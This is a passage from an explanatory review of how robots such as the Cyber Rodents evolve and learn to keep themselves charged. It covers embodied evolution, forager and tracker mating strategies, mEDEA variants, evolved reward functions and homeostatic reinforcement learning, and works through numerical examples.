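This rule selected for recharging more directly than the Lausanne rules did. The Khepera scored just as well with a nearly empty battery as with a full one, provided it reached the charger in time, but a Cyber Rodent with a low battery lost potential offspring even if it never ran out of power. The researchers had removed the explicit score, but their rule turned charge into offspring, so they had still designed in selection for a well-charged battery.

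In the 20 simulation runs Elfwing reports, the new method performed about as well as centralised selection. The only notable difference was that it did better at the start. The robots could therefore manage selection through local meetings alone.

In *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, Doya and Taniguchi (2019) look back on this work and plot the evolved reward functions. Over 40 generations in simulation, the robots evolved clearly different patterns of reward for seeing a battery pack and for seeing another robot's face. Labels on the plots give the average time per success, apparently at successive stages of evolution. The time fell from 40 steps to about 35 for battery packs and from 130 steps to 56 for matings.

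If that reading is right, evolved rewards helped foraging much less than mating. A robot can learn to reach a battery pack fairly quickly without that help because the pack stands still, whereas a potential mate moves and has to be facing the right way. The robots' ability to recharge seems to have come mostly from reinforcement learning.

The meta-parameter τ, or temperature, quickly fell to zero, so the robots always took the action with the highest estimated value and never explored at random. Elfwing thinks the shaping rewards guided the robots so well that they didn't need random exploration. Another meta-parameter, λ, was lower in populations that mated more often, and the correlation was highly significant. Elfwing takes frequent mating as a sign of well-adapted shaping rewards, which would reduce the need to pass the final reward back along the route. The 20 runs show only that frequent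 mating and low λ occurred together. To test the explanation, the researchers could have fixed the shaping rewards and let λ evolve alone.

A robot that never explores is well suited to a world that stays the same. If the lights were above empty battery packs, its inherited potentials would still draw it towards them at first, much as the misplaced lamp drew the Khepera. Unlike the Khepera, whose weights were fixed, a Cyber Rodent would lower its estimates with every failure. Whether it lowered them fast enough to keep its battery from running out would depend on its learning rate, which evolved in a world where the lights were reliable.

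### From simulation to real robots

The researchers transferred the best settings and shaping rewards from simulation to two real Cyber Rodents, but not the finished behaviours. Using their own wheels and cameras, the real robots then learned to forage and mate about as well as the simulated ones had under the same environmental conditions.

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008) got a similar result when they evolved only the shaping rewards and meta-parameters. *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* first tests the method on the mountain-car task, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Elfwing's thesis reports that the best evolved solution improved early performance by a factor of more than 10 and reached reliable behaviour more than 60 times as fast. The researchers also evolved settings for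 a Cyber Rodent that had to collect battery packs, and found no significant difference between learning in simulation and on the real robot.

Elfwing suggests that evolving the conditions for learning could help to close the reality gap. This is plausible because a robot that inherits only a rough guide to what is worth approaching can correct many of the simulator's errors as it learns. A controller with fixed weights carries all of those errors over to the real robot, which is why Seth's low-noise controllers failed. Still, finding no significant difference between two conditions is weak evidence that they are equal, particularly with one or two robots.

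Most of the evolution took place in simulation because real robots are slow. In Elfwing and Doya's later mating experiments, each generation had 80 virtual agents, which shared the arena in groups of four and lived for 288 seconds each. Running one generation on four real robots would take about an hour and a half, and running all 1,000 would take more than two months nonstop.

### Inheriting what a parent has learned

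In all these experiments, offspring inherited a parent's genes but none of the estimates the parent had learned. A program can instead copy learned values directly into the next generation. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist who proposed it for living things.

Elfwing let simulated robots inherit learned skills in a task where they had to find a battery pack, capture it and carry it back to a nest. Evolution arranged smaller skills into a hierarchy, and reinforcement learning trained each skill. If crossover left a branch of the hierarchy intact, the offspring kept the skills in it and continued training them. Inheriting skills could work better than relearning them in each generation, provided the task was hard enough to need a mixture of basic actions.

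The best hierarchy depended strongly on the arena, and evolution tended to remove basic actions that a situation did not require. Inherited skills can therefore become closely tied to one place. Elfwing cites two earlier studies consistent with this. Ackley and Littman found that Lamarckian inheritance was more effective in a stable environment, while Sasaki and Tokoro found that ordinary inheritance was more effective in a changing one.

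### Rewards with survival as a limit

In parallel work, Uchibe and Doya required the robot to survive while it pursued other rewards. They distinguish extrinsic rewards, which the researchers fix in advance, from intrinsic rewards, which the robot calculates from its own sensor readings. The Cyber Rodents received extrinsic rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions, while evolution determined their intrinsic rewards.

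Uchibe and Doya (2009), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, set out the learning method. The robot tries to

maximise the average intrinsic reward, while keeping the average of each extrinsic reward i at or above a threshold Gᵢ.

Uchibe and Doya first tested the method on a small artificial problem with three states, one intrinsic reward and three extrinsic ones, all with thresholds of zero. One action had an intrinsic reward of 2 and extrinsic rewards of 1, −1 and 0. These add up to 2, so a program that simply maximised the total learned to choose that action, which violated the limit on the second extrinsic reward. The constrained program found the correct solution, with an average intrinsic reward of 1 and extrinsic rewards of zero. The researchers ran each method 20 times. If a robot's rewards were simply added together, a large enough intrinsic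 reward could make up for a failure to recharge.

The program directly adjusts the parameters that set the probability of each action, without relying on a table of estimates. At regular intervals it calculates how changing each parameter would affect every average reward. While all the averages are above their limits, it makes whatever change most increases the intrinsic reward. When an average falls to its limit, the program removes the part of the change that would affect that average, and adds a correction if the average is already too low. Suppose the recharging reward is at its limit. If increasing one parameter would raise the intrinsic reward by 3 but reduce recharging, and increasing another would raise it by 1 without affecting recharging, the program changes only the second.

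The researchers choose the thresholds, and their choice strongly affects what the robot learns. In a second simulation, a robotic arm could touch four objects, one with a positive extrinsic reward and one with a negative one. With thresholds of zero, the arm learned to avoid the object with the negative reward. When Uchibe and Doya raised the threshold for the extrinsic reward to 0.5, the arm learned to touch the object with the positive reward and gradually stopped touching the others. Similarly, a high threshold for recharging could make a robot do little except recharge, when a lower one would only make it avoid running out of power.

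In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) used the method on three real Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 metre field with four obstacles and many battery packs. After about 130 minutes, all three were foraging well enough to keep themselves running. The evolved intrinsic rewards encouraged the robots to approach battery packs and other robots when they saw them. Unlike in the *Darwinian embodied evolution* project, evolution took place on the physical robots.

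Uchibe and Doya report that the robots took much longer to learn to avoid obstacles than in their earlier studies, which they attribute to the learning algorithm. They also report that a robot without the constraints only wandered around. Unlike a potential-based shaping reward, an evolved intrinsic reward can change which behaviour is best, so the constraints had to keep the robot's learning tied to survival.

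Selection in this work also relied more on scores than it did in the *Darwinian embodied evolution* project. In an earlier version of the method, Uchibe and Doya (2007) let a robot mate only if it met some of its constraints, then used fitness values to determine which genetic operation followed.

### What the designers built in

The experiments divided the work between designers, evolution and learning in different ways:

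| Experiment | Built in | Evolved | Learned during life | Where evolution ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early work on learning settings | Reward for capturing a pack | Learning rate and exploration | Approaching packs | Simulation |
| Choice between behaviours (2005) | Behaviours trained beforehand | Choice of behaviour and recharge time | Nothing | Simulation, then three real robots |
| *Darwinian embodied evolution* | Separate foraging and mating modules, each with a main reward | Choice of module, meta-parameters and shaping rewards | Foraging and mating | Simulation |
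| Intrinsic rewards (2008) | Extrinsic rewards used as constraints | Intrinsic rewards | Foraging, mating and avoiding obstacles | Three real robots |

The researchers built in the robots' ability to recognise a battery pack. A dedicated chip picked out patches of colour in the camera image, and each kind of object had its own colour. In the later mating experiments, blue marked a battery pack, green the back of another robot and red its face. The learning program received the distance and direction of the nearest pack almost ready-made, much as the Khepera received the brightness of a lamp over its charger.

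The task was harder than the Khepera's in one respect, because the packs were scattered across the floor and no single direction always led to energy. It was easier in another, because foraging and mating were separate modules from the start and the designers had already included a main reward for catching packs. The robots evolved an additional reward for seeing a pack before catching it. This is a narrower result than evolving an attraction to energy in a robot that began with no rewards.

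The magnetic jaw simplified docking because a robot only had to steer to the pack accurately enough for the magnet to take hold, rather than align itself with a charger between two fixed contacts. This still required more accuracy than driving over a painted patch.

### How far the results extend

The main test outside the training conditions was the move from simulation to hardware. In the experiments on the ability to learn, the real arena matched the simulated one, so the move tested the robots' tolerance of imperfect sensors and motors, but not their response to a new layout, a different colour of light or a shortage of packs. Eriksson, Capi and Doya came closer to testing a shortage in an earlier study, where they evolved the learning rate and the temperature for a task in which the number of packs changed while the robot was learning. However, those changes were part of the training,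 because the robots evolved under them.

OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*, the successor to the project's Okinawa laboratory, writes that the work published in 2011 showed how a population of Cyber Rodents could acquire reward functions for survival and reproduction through embodied evolution. That population was simulated. Elfwing described testing on the real robots as the main unrealised goal of the thesis, and considered the two biggest obstacles to be power and the time that evolution and learning would take.

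The real robots could already keep themselves running for hours, as Doya and Uchibe demonstrated in 2005 with a colony of four whose extra reward signals had come from evolution. But according to Elfwing, Doya and Uchibe had programmed the recharging from the battery packs in advance. Elfwing thought this was the simplest way to keep the robots powered but not ideal, since the project was meant to study robots that learn or evolve to maintain their own energy.

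The group planned a second generation of robots that would make the internal battery easier to monitor and recharging from the packs easier to control. It later built two-wheeled robots around smartphones. These robots charge from wireless bases and copy their genes by showing each other QR codes. The group has since used simulations of birth and death to continue studying how rewards evolve, as in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024).

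## How does recharging change when robots must also reproduce?

For the Khepera in Lausanne, a computer compared the controllers' scores and copied the best ones, so the robot only had to drive well and keep its battery charged. In embodied evolution, which the Cyber Rodent project also used, controllers spread when robots meet, so a robot must divide its time between looking for partners and looking for energy. It may leave few offspring if it never stops recharging, but it may run out of power before it meets another robot if it neglects recharging.

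### Evolution without a central computer

Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, reserve the term for groups of at least two robots in which no central program selects the parents, controllers change while the robots are working, and all the robots evolve side by side. Each robot repeats the same steps:

1. It drives with its current controller, which usually starts as a string of random numbers.
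2. If the researchers have set a task, it keeps its own score.
3. When it meets another robot, the two exchange copies of their controllers, and each stores the copy it receives.
4. After a fixed time, or when its energy runs out, it picks one or more stored controllers as parents, mutates or mixes them, and hands control to the result.

This largely avoids the reality gap, because the controllers keep evolving on the robots that use them. But it makes testing unreliable, because a new controller takes over wherever the previous one left the robot, and a good controller may start stuck in a corner. In Lausanne, random wheel movements between turns evened out such differences, but robots that evolve while they work don't pause between turns.

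Selection in embodied evolution also gives a controller more chances to spread if it takes its robot past many others, whatever its score, whereas in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm the score alone determines how many copies a controller can expect to leave.

Watson, Ficici and Pollack introduced the method with eight real robots that evolved to drive towards a light. They tied reproduction to a virtual energy level. According to *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a robot's level rises when it reaches the energy source, here the light, and falls when it sends genes. The robot sends genes at a rate proportional to its level and accepts them at a rate inversely proportional to it. *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (Steyven, 2017) explains that the robots exchanged randomly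 chosen genes, so a controller changed piece by piece.

This rule strongly favours successful robots. Suppose one robot has a level of 8 and another has a level of 2. The first sends genes four times as often, and the second accepts them four times as readily, so the first robot's genes overwrite the second's 16 times as often as the second's overwrite the first's.

The robots drew their power from an electrified floor, and their virtual energy was a separate score that behaved like a fuel gauge. A robot whose score fell to zero kept driving, but it stopped sending genes and took on those of its neighbours. The experiment did not test recharging, but it showed that real robots could evolve without a central computer. Steyven reports that the evolved controllers beat the best ones the researchers had designed by hand.

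### Foragers and trackers

Elfwing and Doya ran their mating experiments only in simulation. An agent died if its charge ran out, and, as in the group's earlier work, a higher charge improved the chance of offspring at each mating. Four simulated Cyber Rodents shared an arena 2.5 metres square with between 4 and 16 energy sources. A captured source reappeared at a random place. Each virtual agent lived for at most 288 seconds, split into three periods with randomly chosen companions.

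To mate, two robots had to face each other at close range, because they exchanged genes through infrared ports that pointed straight ahead. Each agent learned three behaviours during its life: foraging, mating with a robot whose face it could see, and waiting for a potential partner to turn around. A network with five evolved weights chose among these behaviours based on the agent's charge and how close it was to the nearest energy source, the nearest tail lamp and the nearest face.

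Almost all the agents evolved to go to an energy source if they saw nothing else, and to try to mate if they saw only another robot's face. They differed when they saw both an energy source and the back of another robot. Agents that Elfwing and Doya call foragers always went for the energy. Trackers followed the other robot's tail lamp and waited for the robot to turn, as long as their charge was above a threshold that depended on the distances to the lamp and the energy source.

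The clearest example of the two strategies side by side evolved in the arena with four energy sources:

| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical charge needed before waiting | 100 per cent, so they almost never waited | 40 per cent |
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5 per cent | 57.6 per cent |
| Share of life spent waiting | 0.6 per cent | 21.5 per cent |
| Average charge when mating | 81 per cent | 77 per cent |

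Elfwing and Doya ran evolution 10 times at each of seven levels of energy supply, for 1,000 generations each time. Of the 70 final populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 contained distinct groups of both. Mixed populations were rare, but at four of the seven levels of supply, one of them had the most offspring per agent.

A worked case shows what an agent gains by waiting. Each mating gives both partners a chance to produce offspring that carry genes from the two of them, and each partner's chance depends on its own charge. An agent's expected offspring are therefore roughly

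matings × (own charge + partner's charge).

In an all-forager population, agents mated about 10 times with a charge of 0.81, which gives 10 × 1.62 = 16.2 offspring. In a population of trackers, they mated about 13 times with a charge of 0.77, which gives 13 × 1.54 = 20.0 offspring. Both totals match the averages Elfwing and Doya measured. Waiting lowered the trackers' charge by four percentage points but gave them about three more matings, and so about four more offspring.

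Foragers nevertheless survive among trackers because the trackers wait for mates and adjust their paths to meet them. A forager surrounded by trackers mates almost 13 times without waiting itself. With its higher charge, it can expect about 13 × (0.81 + 0.77) = 20.5 offspring, slightly more than the trackers around it. A lone tracker among foragers mates about 12 times and can expect 19.0 offspring, well above the foragers' 16.2. The rarer strategy therefore does better, so neither drives out the other. Unlike foragers, though, trackers have slightly more offspring when they are common than when they are rare.

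Elfwing and Doya checked this by taking agents from the mixed population, building populations with fixed proportions of the two strategies, and repeating each test 100 times. The strategies did equally well when about a quarter of the agents were foragers, or one in each group of four. They describe foragers as a kind of cheater because they rely on others to put in the effort of courtship.

The same population contained two kinds of tracker. Strong trackers almost always waited, while weak trackers waited only when their charge was high and an energy source was close by. A population of weak trackers averaged 18.2 offspring, compared with 16.2 for foragers and 19.7 for strong trackers. All three types could coexist in more than one stable mix, including 25 per cent foragers, 25 per cent weak trackers and 50 per cent strong trackers.

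Elfwing and Doya found no effect of energy supply on which strategy evolved, although scarce energy might be expected to favour foragers. More energy sources only raised the robots' charge at mating, and hence their number of offspring. With only ten runs per level, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even the poorest arena may also have had too much energy to test the effect of scarcity. The trackers in the table evolved there, and they still had 77 per cent charge when mating despite spending a fifth of their lives waiting. An arena with fewer energy sources than robots would have been a harder test.

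Two design choices also shaped the result. After mating, an agent could not choose the mating module again until it had captured an energy source or a set time had passed. This rule pushed agents to alternate between mating and feeding. The five strategy genes sat next to each other at the start of a string of 51 genes, and crossover was rare, so an offspring had only a 0.8 per cent chance of inheriting a mixture of its parents' strategies. Elfwing and Doya acknowledge that more frequent mixing might have prevented separate types from persisting.

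### When controllers spread by radio

The Cyber Rodents' rules still converted charge directly into offspring. *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) presents a method without that link, called mEDEA (minimal Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation). Each robot continually broadcasts its controller over a short distance, and every robot in range stores a copy. At the end of a generation, each robot deletes its own controller, picks a stored one at random, mutates it and starts again. If a robot has received no controllers, it stands still until a passing robot supplies one.

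This procedure selects controllers without measuring how good they are. A controller is more likely to be picked if more robots have stored it. A robot can spread its controller to more robots by lasting longer, which gives it more time to broadcast, and by meeting more robots.

These two advantages can conflict. Suppose, as an invented example, that every robot finishes a generation with five stored controllers. A controller whose robot feeds regularly and meets ten others will average 10 × 1/5 = 2 copies in the next generation. If the robot soon runs out of energy, after meeting only three others, the average is 0.6. But a robot that stays in a crowd without feeding might reach 12 others before its starting energy runs out, giving its controller an average of 2.4. Under these rules, a flat battery harms a controller only by ending its broadcasts, because copies already stored by other robots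 are unaffected.

Bredeche and Montanier tested mEDEA in simulation with and without the need to collect energy. They found that populations adapted to unknown surroundings and coped with abrupt changes, including potentially lethal ones. Steyven notes that the number of active robots can fall steeply after a sudden change before the population recovers. The few that happen to find energy and meet others then supply controllers to the rest.

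In Steyven's own experiments, also in simulation, each of 100 robots started a generation with 1,200 units of energy and used one unit per step. A generation lasted 1,500 steps, so a robot that found nothing stopped 300 steps early. The arena contained 800 tokens worth 100 units each, which reappeared 500 steps after a robot took them. A robot therefore needed three tokens to last the whole generation, and the population needed 300.

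The robots had a good deal of help finding tokens, because one sensor gave the distance and direction of the nearest one. Another sensor gave the remaining energy. The network had 43 inputs and 434 evolved weights.

### Adding a measure of fitness

When robots choose at random among stored controllers, poor controllers can spread. Steyven gives the example of a robot that circles in a corner and avoids tokens. A better robot that passes by stores the bad controller and may later activate it in a busier part of the arena, where many more robots will receive it.

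Steyven therefore added a measure of how well each robot was managing its energy:

relative fitness = (own energy balance − neighbours' average balance) ÷ standard deviation of the neighbours' balances

The balance is the energy the robot has gained, minus the energy it has used, since its current controller started running. Each robot compares itself only with robots in range, so the method still needs no central computer.

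Steyven tried using relative fitness when robots chose among stored controllers. When robots always picked the controller with the highest relative fitness, or picked at random with the odds weighted by fitness, the population had significantly more energy and more active robots than with the original mEDEA. Choosing the better of two randomly drawn controllers made no significant difference, probably because it selected too weakly.

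The other use was to let fitter robots broadcast more. A robot at or below its neighbours' average never broadcast, one two standard deviations above that average always did, and the probability rose linearly in between. For example, if a robot has gained 300 units and its neighbours have gained 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, its relative fitness is 1 and it broadcasts half the time. In another version, the robot always broadcast, but its range depended on its relative fitness. The robot in this example would have a range of 64 × √0.5, or about 45 pixels, instead of the full 64.

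Both versions outperformed the original method over 30 runs of 500 generations. They also outperformed control versions in which a random number replaced the relative fitness, so the improvement came from favouring robots with a good energy balance and not merely from varying the broadcasts.

The advantage disappeared once communication used energy. Steyven took the energy figures from the data sheet of a real radio module, which uses slightly more energy to receive a message than to send one. In the earlier runs, a typical robot had sent 1,100 messages and received 2,200 in a generation. With the new figures, that would have used about 41 + 88 = 129 units of energy, more than the value of a token.

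Under these conditions, robots running the original mEDEA ended with more energy than before, although they collected no more tokens. They received fewer repeated broadcasts of the same controller, which suggests that they had evolved to spend less time near each other. With biased broadcasting, fewer robots remained active at the end of a generation, and Steyven concludes that the bias now harmed survival. A robot with a good energy balance broadcast more often or further, which then reduced that balance. This would matter on real robots, because all radio communication uses power.

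The energy-harvesting results described here all come from simulation. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues ran mEDEA on 20 real e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, but they were studying whether the population would settle on a shared response to an object in the arena. Approaching the object neither helped nor harmed the robots.

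Giving robots a job can also weaken selection for staying charged. Steyven describes an extension of mEDEA called MONEE, in which robots earn credit for tasks and use that credit to choose parents. Haasdijk and colleagues found that MONEE improved task performance even when this shortened the robots' lives. Mondada and Floreano had argued that rewarding a robot only for its job would lead it to recharge. The MONEE result suggests a limit to that argument, since a robot that completes many tasks and dies early can still leave more offspring than one that keeps its battery charged.

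### Does an appetite for energy evolve?

The Cyber Rodents that learned to feed had a built-in reward for capturing energy, and evolution only added to it. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) asked whether such a reward would itself evolve. They simulated round agents that ate food in a walled arena. Each agent had an energy level, which rose by one unit with each normal item of food and fell with time and movement. Low energy and old age made death more likely, and high energy made reproduction more likely.

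These agents reproduced without partners, so reproduction no longer competed with feeding for their time. But at each birth the parent gave the child 40 per cent of its own energy, so a parent with 30 units kept 18 and passed on 12.

The child inherited two numbers, with small mutations, that defined its reward:

reward = food weight × items eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × motor force

Each newborn agent inherited a reward but none of its parent's skills. It started with a random neural network and used that reward to learn how to act by reinforcement learning. An agent whose reward gave food a negative weight would learn to avoid food and would probably die young.

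Both weights started close to zero. After about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for almost all agents in all five runs. Most values exceeded 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. An appetite for energy evolved from rules about birth and death alone, with no fitness function or built-in reward for feeding.

The movement weight was less predictable. It became slightly negative in three runs, which discourages an agent from wasting energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, who have not yet found any food to learn from. The same reward could later make an experienced forager waste energy. A weight that changed with age might solve this problem, but each agent's weights stayed fixed for life.

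The appetite evolved only when food was hard enough to find. In a smaller arena with the same supply, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, and the food weight stayed only slightly above zero. The result was similar when the food always appeared around the centre. If an agent can feed itself by wandering, a mutation that attracts it to food brings little advantage. Seth's low-noise Kheperas likewise evolved to make little use of their battery reading in an arena where a simple driving pattern kept them charged.

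When Kanagawa and Doya periodically moved the food from corner to corner, the food weight evolved as before and the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs. The agents ate almost the same amount as in the original arena, so greater scarcity does not explain the change. The researchers think relocating the food made learning more important and favoured rewards that save energy.

Further tests gave the agents a second kind of food. When this was poor food, worth only 0.2 units, its reward weight varied from negative to positive. A negative weight can make sense because it keeps agents from wasting time on poor food when better food is available. But when the second food was poisonous and drained the agents' energy, its weight still became positive in most runs. The agents survived because they had a stronger appetite for normal food. Evolution had produced a reliable reward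 for the main source of energy, but not accurate rewards for every food.

Energy consumption in the simulation also had to be fairly low. Raising the basic rate from 0.001 to 0.0015 units per step wiped out the population in 30 per cent of trial runs, and raising it to 0.002 did so in 90 per cent. Kanagawa and Doya chose the rates so that populations would last long enough to evolve. Real robots would not have this protection, and in a harsh setting they might run down before any of them developed a useful appetite for energy.

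The evolved reward for an item of food was the same whether the agent was starving or full, although each agent could sense its energy level and learn to act on it. Under the birth rule, extra energy continued to improve even a well-fed agent's chance of reproducing, so there was little selection pressure to reduce the reward when the agent was full.

### When the energy supply can run out or fight back

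Kanagawa and Doya's sequel, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), added predators that fed on the other agents, again only in simulation. The prey ate food as before, and a predator gained 60 per cent of the energy of any prey it caught. Both species inherited weights for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators.

In the standard setting, the eating weight again became positive in both species. The movement weight was positive in the prey but positive in some predators and negative in others. The predators had fewer chances to feed and more reason to save energy. In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which the researchers interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong attraction to other prey.

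When Kanagawa and Doya made hunting easier by giving some predators larger mouths, which could catch prey over a wider angle, those predators' average eating weight became negative. The researchers suggest that a negative weight may keep hunting at a sustainable level. In one run with large mouths, the predators had high weights for eating and for seeing prey shortly before the prey population collapsed, and the predators then died out. The explanation is plausible, but a single collapse is weak evidence for it. Another possible explanation is that large-mouthed predators catch enough prey by accident to survive without a positive eating weight.

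Robots also evolved restraint in mEDEA simulations by Montanier and colleagues. Steyven describes how they left some of the available energy uncollected, and took more when doing so did not endanger the population. The Lausanne charger and Elfwing and Doya's energy sources could not run out, so robots in those experiments did not need to leave energy for others.

More food did not necessarily help the prey. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the rate at which food grew back from 0.4 to 0.6 items per step, the average number of prey fell from about 375 to 342, while the number of predators rose from about 18 to 25 as the extra energy passed up the food chain. But extinctions were so common at the higher rate that the researchers used only 5 of 13 runs, so the surviving populations may not be typical.

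In a final test, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss when it needed roughly 10 to 20 units to stay alive. Yet in all five runs that avoided extinction, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits. They suspect this happened because food tended to accumulate around the pits. An agent drawn to a pit was more likely to find food. Some agents survived three or four falls, although many died close to the pits.

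## Can a robot learn from its own energy level when to recharge?

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, agents evolved to receive the same reward for an item of food whether they were starving or full. Other researchers calculate the reward from the deficit, so that charging brings a larger reward when the battery is low. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that animals act to reduce their needs. Researchers who follow Hull use "drive" to mean a measure of how far an internal quantity, such as battery charge, is from its desired level.

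### Reward as a fall in the drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn Hull's idea into a formula that a reinforcement learning program can use. They wanted to explain how animals behave, but the formula works equally well for a battery. Each internal quantity has a desired level. The drive, D, is the distance between the current levels and the desired ones, and an action earns a reward if it makes D smaller:

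reward = D before the action − D after it

For a robot that needs only charge, one possible distance is the square of the shortfall:

D = (desired charge − current charge)²

Suppose the desired charge is 1.0, a full battery. Charging from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers D from 0.49 to 0.01, so the reward is 0.48. Charging from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers D from 0.04 to 0.01, so the reward is only 0.03.

The emptier robot took in six times as much charge but earned 16 times the reward. If it had taken in only 0.1, it would have earned 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13, still more than four times what the other robot earned for the same charge. The squaring causes this difference. If D were the plain shortfall, 0.1 of charge would earn 0.1 at any battery level.

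The learning program receives the charge level as part of the robot's state, so it can value the same place differently when the battery is full and when it is low. Designers don't have to set a charge threshold for returning to the charger. In principle, the robot learns to turn back when recharging is worth more than carrying on, and that point can depend on how far away the charger is.

Squaring the shortfall in charge also favours reliable chargers. Suppose a robot at half charge can choose between a charger that always adds 0.2 and one that adds 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both add 0.2 on average, but the robot earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 from the first and an average of (0.25 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.12 from the second. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents likewise learned to prefer the less risky of two places with the same average payoff.

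### Why leave the charger?

With this reward alone, a robot does best by staying on the charger. Suppose it leaves with a full battery, works until its charge is 0.5, and then recharges completely. If the trip counts as two steps, the rewards are −0.25 and +0.25. With a discount rate of 0.9, they total −0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.025, which is less than the zero a robot gets by never leaving.

The same thing happens with any numbers. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward is also the behaviour that keeps the discounted sum of the drive lowest. If γ is the discount rate and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drive at successive steps, the discounted rewards add up to

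D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting charge fixes D₀, so the robot can increase the total only by keeping its later drives small. Without discounting, later gains cancel earlier losses of charge, and only the first and last charge levels affect the total. A robot that nearly ran flat before recharging would then score as well as one that never fell below 0.8. Keramati and Gutkin therefore argue that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its internal state stable.

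Their proof suits a model of an animal's body, but a robot's owner usually wants the battery charged only so that the robot can work. Selecting the Lausanne robots for lifespan alone would likewise have rewarded them for staying charged, whether or not they did any work.

The simplest remedy is to also reward the robot for doing its job. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes an agent with a battery sensor, a location sensor and a detector for the charging station. A gap between the actual and desired battery levels activates a drive called Survival, but the agent can also receive rewards unrelated to its drives. In the example above, a reward of more than 0.025 for the job at the first step would make the trip worthwhile. The designer has to choose the size of this reward, and if it is too large, the robot may work until its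 battery is flat.

Another remedy is to set the desired level below a full battery. Charging past that level then counts as a loss, just as eating past fullness does in Keramati and Gutkin's model. With a desired charge of 0.8, going from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a reward of −0.01. The robot would then leave the charger, but it probably wouldn't go far. Once its charge fell slightly below 0.8, it would be rewarded for going back and recharging, much as Godzik's supervisor without a memory hovered at the edge of the charging area.

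Some designers of social robots, which interact with people, make the robot ignore small deficits. The review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes their rule, in which a motivation is zero and triggers no behaviour if its drive is below an activation level. Above that level, the motivation equals the drive plus a second term. With an activation level of 0.25 and the squared drive used here, a robot would ignore its battery until the charge fell to 0.5. The robot could do other things until then, but it would again depend on a fixed threshold, which learning was supposed to replace.

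### When the motors are hot as well

A second need can also give the robot a reason to move, if it has to go somewhere else to satisfy it. Suppose the robot's motors overheat and cool down only in a shaded part of the room. The drive must now combine two shortfalls, and Keramati and Gutkin's general formula does this with two adjustable numbers, n and m:

D = (|charge shortfall|ⁿ + |excess heat|ⁿ)^(1/m)

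With n = 2 and m = 1, the formula adds the two squares, so charging from 0.3 to 0.9 still earns 0.48 at any motor temperature, as long as that temperature doesn't change during charging.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the reward for charging also depends on how hot the motors are. When they are cool, charging from 0.3 to 0.9 again gives a reward of 0.48. If the excess heat is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, the same charge lowers D from 0.55 to 0.25, so the reward is only 0.30.

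| | Squares added (n = 2, m = 1) | Needs interact (n = 4, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Charging from 0.3 to 0.9, motors cool | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Charging from 0.3 to 0.9, excess heat 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Removing all the excess heat, charge 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Removing all the excess heat, charge 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The interaction gives the larger need more weight. For the robot with a charge of 0.3 and hot motors, charging is worth about twice as much as cooling if the squares are simply added, but five times as much if the needs interact. Keramati and Gutkin chose this kind of formula, with n greater than m and m greater than 1, because animals show the same effect. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

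The table also depends on the designer's decision to treat an excess heat of 0.5 as comparable to a charge shortfall of 0.5. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, had already proposed a framework that keeps drive levels comparable and lets the drives' priorities change during the robot's life. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) explains that each drive in the 2006 framework runs from 0 (complete dissatisfaction) to 1 (complete satisfaction). The reward is the sum of the drives, each multiplied by its current priority.

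Suppose charge and cooling both have a priority of 0.5. Raising the satisfaction of the charge drive by 0.2 adds 0.1 to the reward. If chargers become scarce and the priority of charge rises to 0.8, the same improvement adds 0.16. A robot with every drive satisfied earns the maximum reward at every step, so this reward also favours staying put unless a need requires the robot to move.

Konidaris and Barto's own experiment used only one agent, apparently simulated, with drives for two kinds of resource, according to *Creatures Learn Action Selection in a Multi-Motivational System* (2006), a student project that built on their framework. The experiment illustrates how priorities adapt, but it falls far short of showing that a robot could keep a real battery charged.

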